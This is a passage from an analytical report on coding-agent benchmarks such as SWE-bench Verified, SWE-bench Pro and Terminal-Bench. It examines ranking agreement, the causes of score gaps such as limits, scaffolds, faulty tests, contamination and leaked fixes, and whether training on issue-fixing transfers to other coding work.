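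The margins of error for DeepSWE are somewhat too narrow because they treat five runs on one task as runs on five different tasks. But even with only one attempt at each of the 113 tasks, chance could produce a gap of only about 12 points. GPT-5.5 also leads in Datacurve's own results with mini-SWE-agent, 67.0% to 59.0%, so the order on DeepSWE doesn't depend on the scaffold.

The order on Pro is less certain because these scores come from the public version, and Gupta and colleagues report no cleaned scores for these four models. Opus 4.6 lost 7 points on the cleaned version. If the leak helped Opus 4.8 as much, Opus 4.8 would still lead GPT-5.5 by about 2 points, too little to establish a reversal. But the gap between the two models would still have shifted by about 15 points between datasets, which leaks alone don't explain.

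It isn't clear what explains the difference between the two datasets' results. DeepSWE's tasks are original and need longer changes than Pro's, but models from one company may also share training that suits one dataset better. The comparison includes only one model from outside Anthropic, so it can't settle the question.

### Where rankings agree

Over a broader range of models, rankings can be very stable even when the tasks differ a lot. Gupta and colleagues ran 21 models on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the rank correlation calculated from the scores is 0.96. Claude Opus 4.6 is first on both, tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Verified. Qwen3-Coder 30B is last on both, with 51.4% on Verified and 17.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.

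Those Terminal-Bench scores come from runs without the benchmark's usual limits on time and memory. When thirteen of the models also ran with the limits, their order was similar, but GPT-5.2 dropped from fifth place to ninth, and GPT-5.3 overtook Opus 4.6 for first. The tasks and tests were the same, so even on one dataset the order near the top depends partly on these limits.

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of scores, for ten models from seven developers. All ten are openly released models in their finished form, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2 and Gemma 4 26B. The rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in nine languages, is 0.96. Between Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, it is 0.83. The developers published most of the scores themselves, using different scaffolds, which makes the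 agreement more impressive.

Two models account for most of the disagreement between the Verified and Terminal-Bench rankings. Kimi K2 scores 71.3% on Verified, 19 points above Gemma 4 26B's 52.0%. On Terminal-Bench it scores 34.8%, 4 points below Gemma's 39.0%. The 4-point gap could be due to chance or to the different scaffolds, but Kimi's large lead on Verified clearly doesn't carry over.

### Why a wide range of abilities raises the correlation

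Two datasets' rankings can correlate highly across many models even if the order at the top is unreliable. Suppose chance and small differences between the tasks move every score by up to 3 points. That could easily swap agents scoring 79% and 80%, but not agents scoring 50% and 80%. A group with many large gaps will therefore have a higher rank correlation than a group of similar agents, even if both groups are tested on the same two datasets.

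The 21 models from Gupta and colleagues score between 51% and 81% on SWE-bench Verified, and the rank correlation with Terminal-Bench 2 is 0.96. Among the ten best models on Verified, which all score between 76.8% and 80.8%, the correlation is only 0.67. Among the ten models from Yu and colleagues, the correlation between Verified and Terminal-Bench drops from 0.83 to 0.20 when the three best and the worst on Verified are left out.

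A correlation of 0.96 across 21 models is good evidence that a model far behind on Verified will also be behind on Terminal-Bench, but weak evidence about the order of two models a point apart. This matters because people mostly use rankings to choose between the leading agents.

### Agreement with simpler coding tests

Yu and colleagues also looked at tests that don't involve an agent, such as writing one short function. They wanted to predict which base models (models that have had only their initial training) would become good coding agents after further training. They compared the base models' scores on each test with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

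| Test taken by the base model | Kind of task | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| RepoBench XFirst | Completing code that depends on other files | 0.83 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicting a program's output | 0.76 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solving programming competition problems | 0.46 |
| CRUXEval-I | Predicting a program's input | 0.39 |
| MBPP | Writing a short function | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | Writing a short function | −0.39 |

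The correlations for MBPP and HumanEval are near zero or negative, so the order of models on these tests doesn't help predict their order as agents. These correlations don't show that writing functions and fixing repositories require unrelated abilities, because the comparison changes both the task and the model. Each developer trained its base model further in its own way. MBPP scores also span a narrower range (67.2% to 86.0%) than Verified scores (38.8% to 80.6%). Because there are only ten models, a different selection could change several of these correlations considerably.

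Yu and colleagues got better predictions by using parts of real agent runs. They took successful runs by strong agents and found the step at which the patch first passed the task's tests. They then gave a base model everything before that step and measured how much probability it assigned to the agent's next action. When the runs came from DeepSWE, the ten base models' scores on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and 0.83 with their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. So a measurement on one agentic dataset can predict a ranking on another, and does so better when the second dataset also consists of repository tasks.

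### A precedent from image recognition

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether image-recognition results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that had been the field's standard benchmark for years, held on new images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones.

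This gives some reason to expect rankings to hold on a new dataset built to the same rules, such as a fresh collection of GitHub issues. It is less relevant to a move from SWE-bench Verified to DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench, where the tasks, descriptions and scoring also change.

### Benchmark rankings and users' ratings

People who use coding agents at work care about more than whether hidden tests pass. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark results with ratings from OpenHands users. The study covered over 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 people. The platform randomly assigned a model to each conversation and, each time the agent finished a request, invited the user to rate its work from one to five stars.

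In the first experiment, users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 5.9%. In the second, they rated GPT-5 lower than Claude Sonnet 4 by 7.8%. The researchers sorted the rated sessions by type of work and matched each type with a benchmark. The table shows how ratings and benchmark scores changed from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, so a positive number means GPT-5 did better.

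| Type of work | Change in users' ratings | Change on the matching benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Repairing automated builds and tests | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Deep research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing a program from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

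GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types of work. Users' preferences differed from the benchmark results for three of these types, most of all for writing programs from scratch, which was one of users' most common tasks.

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues also tested whether the types of work with the largest gains on benchmarks had the largest gains in ratings. They report a correlation of 0.66 for the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, and a weak negative one for the change to GPT-5. The second figure is unreliable because it is −0.11 in their text, −0.18 in their table, and about +0.30 when calculated from the seven rows above. With seven points, one row can change a correlation a lot, so directly comparing which model came out ahead is more informative.

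The ratings have limits too. Only about 5% of interactions received one, mostly from people who wrote more messages, and some rows may be based on as few as 35 ratings. Satisfaction can also depend on an agent's speed or manner as well as the quality of its code. But users working with GPT-5 sent 32% fewer messages and pushed code to their repositories 16% less often, which suggests that they got less out of the sessions.

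One likely reason for the mismatch is that agents in most benchmarks receive a complete description and work alone, while the median user in this study sent ten messages. An agent that works better alone may still be worse at inferring what a user wants from a short request.

### Rankings of code review tools

Code review tools comment on proposed changes instead of writing them. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 of these tools in two ways. The first ranking uses public GitHub activity and counts a comment as useful if the developer then acted on it. The second uses 50 pull requests in which experts had marked 136 problems for the tools to find.

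How well the rankings agree depends on the measure. The two rankings by precision, the share of a tool's comments that are useful, have a correlation of 0.69. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 11 tools, and its 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the tools by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of the relevant problems that a tool finds), the two orders did not agree.

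They had expected this, because the two sources define a missed problem differently. A developer may leave a real problem for later, in which case the first ranking doesn't count it. The experts may also mark problems that the developer would consider unimportant. The tools that make the most useful comments are broadly the same in both settings, but the best tool overall depends on who decides which problems matter.

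Rankings can also differ because a product changes while researchers are measuring it. Qodo ranked tenth in precision on the GitHub data and fifth on the experts' set, but two-thirds of its GitHub data came from an old version that scored 13 points lower than the new one. Without Qodo, the correlation between the two precision rankings rises to 0.78, so part of the apparent difference between the datasets came from Qodo's change of version.

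## Why does the same agent score lower on another dataset?

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 resolves 96.0% of SWE-bench Verified but only 79.2% of SWE-bench Pro. The most obvious explanation is that Pro's tasks are harder, as their gold patches are more than seven times as long on average. Training on Verified's published solutions could also have raised the first score, and faulty tests in Pro could have lowered the second. The two scores may also come from different scaffolds, or from runs with different limits on time, cost or memory.

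The table compares the developers' published scores with those that Gupta and colleagues measured in a single scaffold.

| Model | Verified, developer | Pro, developer | Verified, one scaffold | Pro, one scaffold | Gap in one scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% | 96.6% | 79.5% | 17.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 88.8% | 68.5% | 20.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 80.8% | 57.5% | 23.3 points |
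| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 79.3% | 56.5% | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | 80.8% | 54.0% | 26.8 points |

Using a single scaffold changes each gap by at most about 4 points, so differences between the developers' scaffolds explain little of the gap. For newer Claude models, the gap is smaller in percentage points, but the ratio of failure rates is larger. Opus 4.6 failed about twice as often on Pro as on Verified, and Opus 5 failed six times as often. Either Pro has tasks that even much better models can't pass, or Verified has tasks that they pass too easily, and there is evidence for both.

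### Limits on cost and turns

In the first version of their SWE-bench Pro paper, released in September 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that every model scored below 25%, with GPT-5 best at 23.3%, while leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. In the launch announcement, they attributed the drop to the new benchmark's difficulty and realism. The second version of the paper puts the scores below 45% instead.

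In a note dated 3 October, Deng and colleagues explained that stopping each of the original runs at 50 turns or $2 had held the models back. (The first version of the paper mentions a maximum of 200 turns.) They repeated the runs on the same scaffold, SWE-agent, with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 17.6% to 42.7% and GPT-5's from 23.3% to 36.3%, although the tasks had not become easier.

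The limits also affected the ranking. GPT-5 led Sonnet 4 by 6 points under the tight limits and trailed it by 6 under the loose ones, although the GPT-5 rerun used high reasoning effort and the original may not have.

Sonnet 4's published score on Verified is 72.7%, so its score on Pro was 55 points lower at launch and 30 points lower after the rerun. Stopping the agent early caused almost half of the launch gap, which had seemed to be due to harder tasks. Pro's tasks are longer and need more turns, so a turn limit that rarely stops a run on Verified can stop many on Pro.

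Even scores on the same dataset can come from runs with different limits. Epoch AI limits agents on SWE-bench Verified to 2 million newly processed tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and 20 million re-read from a cache. An agent that exceeds either limit must submit whatever work it has done. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, but that matters much less, since excluding them on another leaderboard would change GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

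### The scaffold

Scaffolds explain little of the gap in the first table because each developer had chosen one that suited its model. A poorly matched scaffold can lower scores far more. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, ran three OpenAI models on SWE-bench Pro in both Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool.

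| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The smaller models scored 12 to 15 points lower in Terminus-2, and CAIS reports a 25-point difference for the older GPT-5. Comparing a Verified score from Codex CLI with a Pro score from Terminus-2 would therefore show a large gap even if the two datasets were equally hard.

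Claude models' scores did not drop in the same way. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, higher than the 53.4% that Anthropic reports. It leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points when both run in Terminus-2 but trails it by 4 in the companies' own figures.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the dataset caused the remaining failures (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, February 2026).

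OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. In one, the agent must make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour missing from the description. One gold patch for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate bugs, but the task description covers only one of them. The remaining seven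 tasks had other problems.

OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 Verified tasks it examined (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, and some of the 362 tasks it didn't examine may also be flawed.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't clearly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

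OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much each answer revealed beyond what the questions had, and people checked the strongest cases. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or gold patches. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recalled the fix's exact change to a pattern for valid usernames.

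These tests show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but they don't measure how many points this added to their scores, because a model may remember a fix it could have worked out anyway. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gave no estimate of the overall effect.

Newer scores give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.6% in Gupta and colleagues' runs, so it failed about 17 tasks per run. It must have passed at least 65 of the 82 flawed ones, which account for 13 points of its score. The model may have passed some of these by remembering the fix and others by guessing names correctly. Some tests may also have been repaired since the audit, and the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

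### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent both problems when they built it. They took public code only from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on it, had people check the tests, and listed the names that the tests expect. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro, it found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory.

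OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), by the software vendor Hyrax, dates the withdrawal to 8 July and notes that the defects distort successes as well as failures. A separate audit of the whole public set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks can't be solved as written, some because the tests require the exact class names used in the original solution.

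How much broken tasks contribute to the gap depends on the model. Opus 5 fails about 20% of Pro, which is less than the estimated share of broken tasks. It must therefore pass at least about a third of the broken tasks, and all of its failures could be on the others. Its 17-point gap is thus weak evidence that Pro's sound tasks are harder for it. Claude Sonnet 4 fails 56% of Pro in the same scaffold, so broken tasks can account for little more than half of its failures.

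### What a fall on new tasks proves

A model can't have memorised a fix that was written after its training ended. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) uses this to look for inflated scores. Its software filtered about 450,000 pull requests linked to GitHub issues, using rules similar to SWE-bench's. A language model then worked out how to install each project. After the usual check that the gold patch makes failing tests pass, 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories remained, with no manual work on individual tasks.

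The benchmark uses a smaller selection of tasks, initially 294. Badertdinov and colleagues run every model five times in the same simple scaffold. They record when each issue was created and mark a result as possibly contaminated if it includes issues older than the model's release.

They compared seven openly released models on Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Relative fall |
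|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% |

Every model did worse on the new tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues conclude, cautiously, that contamination might have inflated some of the Verified scores.

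The new tasks may also be harder. Human annotators removed unclear and unfair tasks from Verified, whereas a language model rates the tasks in SWE-rebench. Badertdinov and colleagues found that this model agreed with humans on whether the tests were fair only 67% of the time. They acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score. The scores of a model that had never seen SWE-bench would show how much harder the new tasks are, but all seven models came out after SWE-bench and may have seen it.

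Comparing two models on the same tasks is more informative, because any difference in difficulty between the datasets affects both models. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on Verified but did no better on the new tasks. The gain on Verified could have come from exposure to the solutions, or from training on similar tasks that didn't carry over to the new ones. The lack of a gain on the new tasks could also be due to chance, since the scores there are less precise.

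GPT-4.1's score on new tasks fell from 31.1% for those from January 2025 to 26.7% for those from March and April. The other 12 models tested on both batches gained about 1 point on average, so the later batch was probably not harder in general. GPT-4.1's fall therefore needs an explanation specific to that model, and contamination is only one possibility.

Agents can also score lower on private code, and as with new tasks, the cause is unclear. SWE-bench Pro includes 276 tasks from companies' unpublished repositories. In the launch runs, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public tasks and 14.9% on these, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The models can't have trained on the private code unless it leaked, which could explain the lower scores. But commercial code may also be harder to work with, and the 50-turn limit may have cut off more runs on it.

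### Fixes left in the test environment

Contamination happens during training, but an agent can also find a solution while it works on a task. As described in the comparison of rankings, the public version of SWE-bench Pro contained later project history, including the real fixes. Access to these fixes raises scores on Pro, so the gap from Verified looks smaller than it is.

With the later history removed, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, and its gap from Verified grew from 23 points to 30. Gupta and colleagues report this drop as "up to 6.9%", meaning percentage points; relative to the original score, it is 12%. That maximum covers only the 13 proprietary models in their main comparison, since Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14 points.

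Most models hardly used the leak. Only Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 lost more than 3 points, and the other ten proprietary models changed by about 1 point or less.

Gupta and colleagues also counted the tasks that an agent resolved after displaying the real fix. For GPT-5.4, these made up 5.3% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 3.3 points without the later history, perhaps because it could have solved some of them anyway. For Opus 4.6, they made up 4.7%, but its score fell by 6.9 points. The count leaves out indirect hints, such as later changes that build on the fix.

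The leak may have affected developers' published scores too. CAIS hid the project history and blocked access to GitHub before running GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. The agent scored 3 points lower than OpenAI had reported, about as much as Gupta and colleagues attribute to the leak, but a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

### Time, memory and machines

Terminal-Bench 2's time limit includes time spent installing software, waiting for the model's servers and retrying failed requests. Running several tasks on one machine also slows their downloads. An agent can therefore score lower because the evaluator's servers are slow.

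Gupta and colleagues report that removing the limits on time and memory raises scores by roughly 5 to 10 points, though gains for individual models vary more widely. GPT-5.2 gained 11.9 points (from 62.7% to 74.6%) and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 9.2, but Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.7. Most of the gains came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time, such as training a text classifier. No single correction could therefore make scores with and without limits comparable.

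Measurements of speed also depend on the machine. Chen, Sun and colleagues ran the experts' patches 12 times across four types of cloud machine. The table shows how many patches made the program faster every time, and how many met their dataset's qualifying conditions every time.

| Dataset | Tasks | Always faster than the original code | Always met the dataset's rule | Median change in running time | Typical variation between runs |
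|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% | 3.8 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% | 2.4 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.4 points |

SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings varied least, because its reference patches save almost no time. GSO's patches save a lot of time, but its rule generally requires every selected test of a task to run at least 1.2 times as fast as before, so one slow test in one of the 12 runs is enough to break it. This probably explains why 52 GSO patches were always faster than the original code but did not always qualify.

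On GSO, an agent has to reach 95% of the expert's speed, so a patch close to that threshold could succeed on one machine and fail on another. Chen, Sun and colleagues ran only the experts' patches on the four machine types, so we don't know how many points an agent's score would change.

### How to divide a gap among its causes

The way to find out how much each cause contributes is to change one thing at a time and rerun the agent. For Claude Sonnet 4, published results cover several of the steps between Verified and Pro:

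| Change | Verified | Pro | Gap | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: Anthropic's Verified score and the launch score on Pro | 72.7% | 17.6% | 55.1 points | |
| Loosen the limits on Pro | 72.7% | 42.7% | 30.0 points | 25.1 points |
| Use one scaffold for both datasets | 72.0% | 44.3% | 27.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Remove the later history from Pro | 72.0% | 44.1% | 27.9 points | −0.2 points |

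The limits account for 25 points, and the scaffold and the leak account for almost none. The third row does not isolate a single change, because Gupta and colleagues also used different prompts and turn limits from those behind the earlier scores. The last two changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The order in which the scaffold and limits are changed can affect how much of the score difference is attributed to each. Suppose an agent scores 20% in scaffold X with tight limits and 40% with loose ones, while in scaffold Y it scores 35% and 45%. Going from X with tight limits to Y with loose ones adds 25 points. If the limits change first, they account for 20 of those points and the scaffold for 5. If the scaffold changes first, it accounts for 15 and the limits for 10. Detecting this requires running all four combinations, and each contribution should then be reported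 as a range, in this case 10 to 20 points for the limits and 5 to 15 for the scaffold.

Some mix of faulty tests, contamination and harder tasks accounts for the remaining 28 points or so of Sonnet 4's gap. One can estimate the effect of faulty tests by removing the flawed tasks from both datasets and recalculating the scores. If Sonnet 4 failed all the flawed tasks (16.4% of Verified and about 30% of Pro), it would score 86% on the rest of Verified and 63% on the rest of Pro, a gap of 23 points. If it passed all the flawed tasks on Verified, say because it remembered the fixes, but still failed those on Pro, it would score only 67% on the rest of Verified, and the gap would shrink to about 4 points. The second case is extreme, but one can't rule it out from total scores alone. Checking the agent's result on each task the audits flagged would show which case is closer to the truth.

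Anyone who can afford the runs can measure the effects of limits, scaffolds, machines and leaked history by rerunning the public tasks. Contamination is harder to measure because developers rarely disclose exactly what their models trained on. The effect of harder tasks is the part of the score gap that remains after accounting for the other causes, so it is also unknown without an estimate of contamination.

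A new set of tasks built exactly like Verified, including the human checks, would help separate the effects of contamination and difficulty. A model's drop in score from Verified to the new set would mostly reflect contamination. Its further drop from the new set to Pro would mostly reflect difficulty, provided flawed tasks were removed from both. SWE-rebench provides new tasks but not the human checks.

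## Does training for one benchmark improve other coding work?

Developers of open models often raise their benchmark scores by training a model further on trajectories in which an agent fixes GitHub issues. Contamination may explain part of the gain. Any remaining gain may come from the model getting better at programming in general, or only at fixing issues inside a scaffold. Shibaev and colleagues at JetBrains Research tried to determine which by testing such models on other kinds of programming tasks.

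### Three kinds of task from Django

The tasks come from Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. A model can hardly gain 30 points on Verified without getting better at Django issues, so any general improvement should be easiest to see on other Django work.

In method generation, the model receives a file with one method's body missing, along with the method's signature and a description, and writes the body. In method completion, it receives the file up to the middle of a method and writes the rest of the method. In program repair, it receives a file with one broken method and the output of the failing tests, and returns a corrected method. To find the tests for each method, the researchers replaced its body with a line that returns nothing and recorded which of Django's tests then failed. An answer is correct if it passes all those tests.

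Shibaev and colleagues also wanted to train models on these tasks. In Django, one class often inherits methods from another, so a random split could have put nearly the same code in both the training and test data. To avoid this, they kept each class together with all its ancestors and descendants, which left 3,180 methods for training and 359 for testing. They also added a test less similar to the training data, made up of 341 competition problems from LiveCodeBench that involve no repository.

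### Gains on SWE-bench, few gains elsewhere

They tested seven public checkpoints, which are versions of models saved after further training. The developers report that these checkpoints score 13 to 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the original models. Across the four other tests, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10. The table shows three of the seven checkpoints, with the change from the original model in brackets. DeepSWE-Preview is unrelated to Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark.

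| Test | SWE-agent-LM-32B | SWE-agent-LM-7B | DeepSWE-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 40.2% (+33.2) | 15.2% (+13.4) | 42.2% (+19.2) |
| Method generation | 66.6% (+2.5) | 5.9% (−47.1) | 67.7% (+0.3) |
| Method completion | 55.2% (−5.0) | 2.2% (−48.8) | 44.3% (+0.8) |
| Program repair | 40.1% (−7.2) | 1.7% (−16.2) | 51.3% (+4.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% (−2.9) | 6.7% (−8.5) | 60.1% (−0.9) |

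DeepSWE-Preview is the only checkpoint with more gains than losses. Two others have two gains and two losses each, and four declined on most tasks (the paper's text gives five, but its table shows four). Six of the ten gains are on method generation, where every checkpoint except SWE-agent-LM-7B improved slightly.

Each model had one attempt per task, and on tests of this size, chance could produce a difference of about 7 points. None of the ten gains is that large. Seven of the declines exceed 8 points, but they come from only three checkpoints. If gains and declines were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 18 declines and 10 gains would occur almost one time in five. No gain on the other tests was close to the one on SWE-bench, but the results are weak evidence that this kind of training usually does harm.

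In a second experiment, Shibaev and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 32B, on each of the three Django tasks separately. All six trained models improved on the task they had trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, their scores rose in five cases and fell in 13. For example, the 32B model trained on completion rose from 60.2% to 74.7% on completion but fell from 47.4% to 24.5% on repair. The researchers used standard settings without trying to optimise them, so better settings might lead to smaller declines.

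### Wrong format or wrong code

A model can fail these tests by writing wrong code or by presenting correct code in a form that the evaluation software can't read. Shibaev and colleagues compared the seven checkpoints with their original models on every Django task and found that the share of correct answers fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. Of the answers that went from right to wrong, 47% failed on format, such as extra tags or bad indentation. The other 53% failed on substance, such as code that ran but failed a test.

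SWE-agent-LM-7B had the worst format problems. It kept wrapping its answers in tags, as if it were still working in a scaffold, and its versions of 113 methods that the original model had generated correctly could not run. This matters to a developer who wants to use the model for completion, but it is little evidence of whether the model can still write the method.

Only two checkpoints, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes failed to follow the format instructions. The average change for the other five on the three Django tasks, calculated from the published scores, is −1.6 points. So format failures account for much of the decline, but the code itself doesn't seem to have improved.

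### The same models inside a scaffold

The main tests required a single reply, but the checkpoints had been trained to work over many steps. In an appendix, Shibaev and colleagues repeated the method generation test inside the SWE-agent scaffold, where the model had ten steps and had to open the file itself.

| Model | Single reply | In SWE-agent, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
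| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

Inside the scaffold, the original 32B model scored 8.6%, and the trained model scored 31 points higher on a kind of task it had not trained on. The original could write 64% of the methods when it received the file directly, so its low score inside the scaffold probably reflects trouble with the scaffold more than with Python. With 75 steps, the trained model reached 63.5%. Shibaev and colleagues did not give the original model 75 steps, so it might have reached a similar score.

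The results in this appendix limit what we can conclude from the main result. Training on issue-fixing trajectories transferred poorly to single-step tasks, though some benefit carried over to another task in the same scaffold. The models are also old and started with low scores on SWE-bench Verified, between 1.8% and 23.0%, so much of their gain there may have come from learning to use a scaffold at all.

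*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on trajectories in which a stronger model tried to reproduce an earlier patch. Trajectories that reproduced none of the patch's lines worked about as well for training as those that reproduced all of them. The paper suggests that early gains come from learning to navigate a codebase and turn intentions into edits, and that models can learn these skills even when the final code is incorrect.

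In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 500 trajectories of a task in which the agent had to find the function that matched a description and write a comment there, without fixing any code. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.8% to 12.8%, compared with 10.6% after training on 491 trajectories of solved issues. Most of the benefit disappeared when the training task had the agent describe its plan in a message instead of editing the file. Training on competition problems placed in an otherwise empty repository also helped little. These last two tests used only 50 easy issues, but the results are consistent with those of Shibaev and colleagues, whose issue-trained models mostly failed to improve on competition problems.

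### Training on one kind of task or several

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) tested whether training on issues helps with other tasks in a scaffold, as it should if learning to operate the scaffold were all that mattered. The paper used two further benchmarks. In SWT-Bench, the agent writes a test that reproduces a reported bug, and in Commit-0, it rebuilds a whole library. All the models below started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

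| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Lite | Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| SWE-Gym, issues only | 20.6% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| R2E-Gym, issues only | 34.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| SWE-smith, issues only | 40.2% | 13.8% | 7.5% |
| SWE-Playground, mixed tasks | 31.2% | 18.1% | 10.4% |

Two of the three models trained only to fix issues became worse at writing tests, and the third improved. All three improved a little at rebuilding libraries. The SWE-smith model is SWE-agent-LM-32B, which gained little on the Django tasks. So training on issue-fixing can improve other coding work in a scaffold, but it doesn't do so reliably.

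The mixed data come from 28 invented software projects. A language model proposed each project and divided it into tasks, and agents wrote the tests and the code. The model trained on only 704 trajectories from these projects did best on SWT-Bench and Commit-0, but 183 of those trajectories were about reproducing bugs and 28 were about building libraries. This shows that one model can learn several kinds of work, but not that its training helps with kinds it has never practised.

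The same study's comparison of 7B models is a closer test of transfer. A model trained only on 213 issue trajectories resolved 11.0% of SWE-bench Verified and did no better than the original model on SWT-Bench. Adding 280 trajectories of general project work left the SWE-bench score at 11.0%. Also adding the bug-reproduction and library trajectories raised it to 17.0%. Training on other tasks therefore seems to have helped the model resolve issues, although the last step also made the training set 43% larger, which may explain some of the gain.

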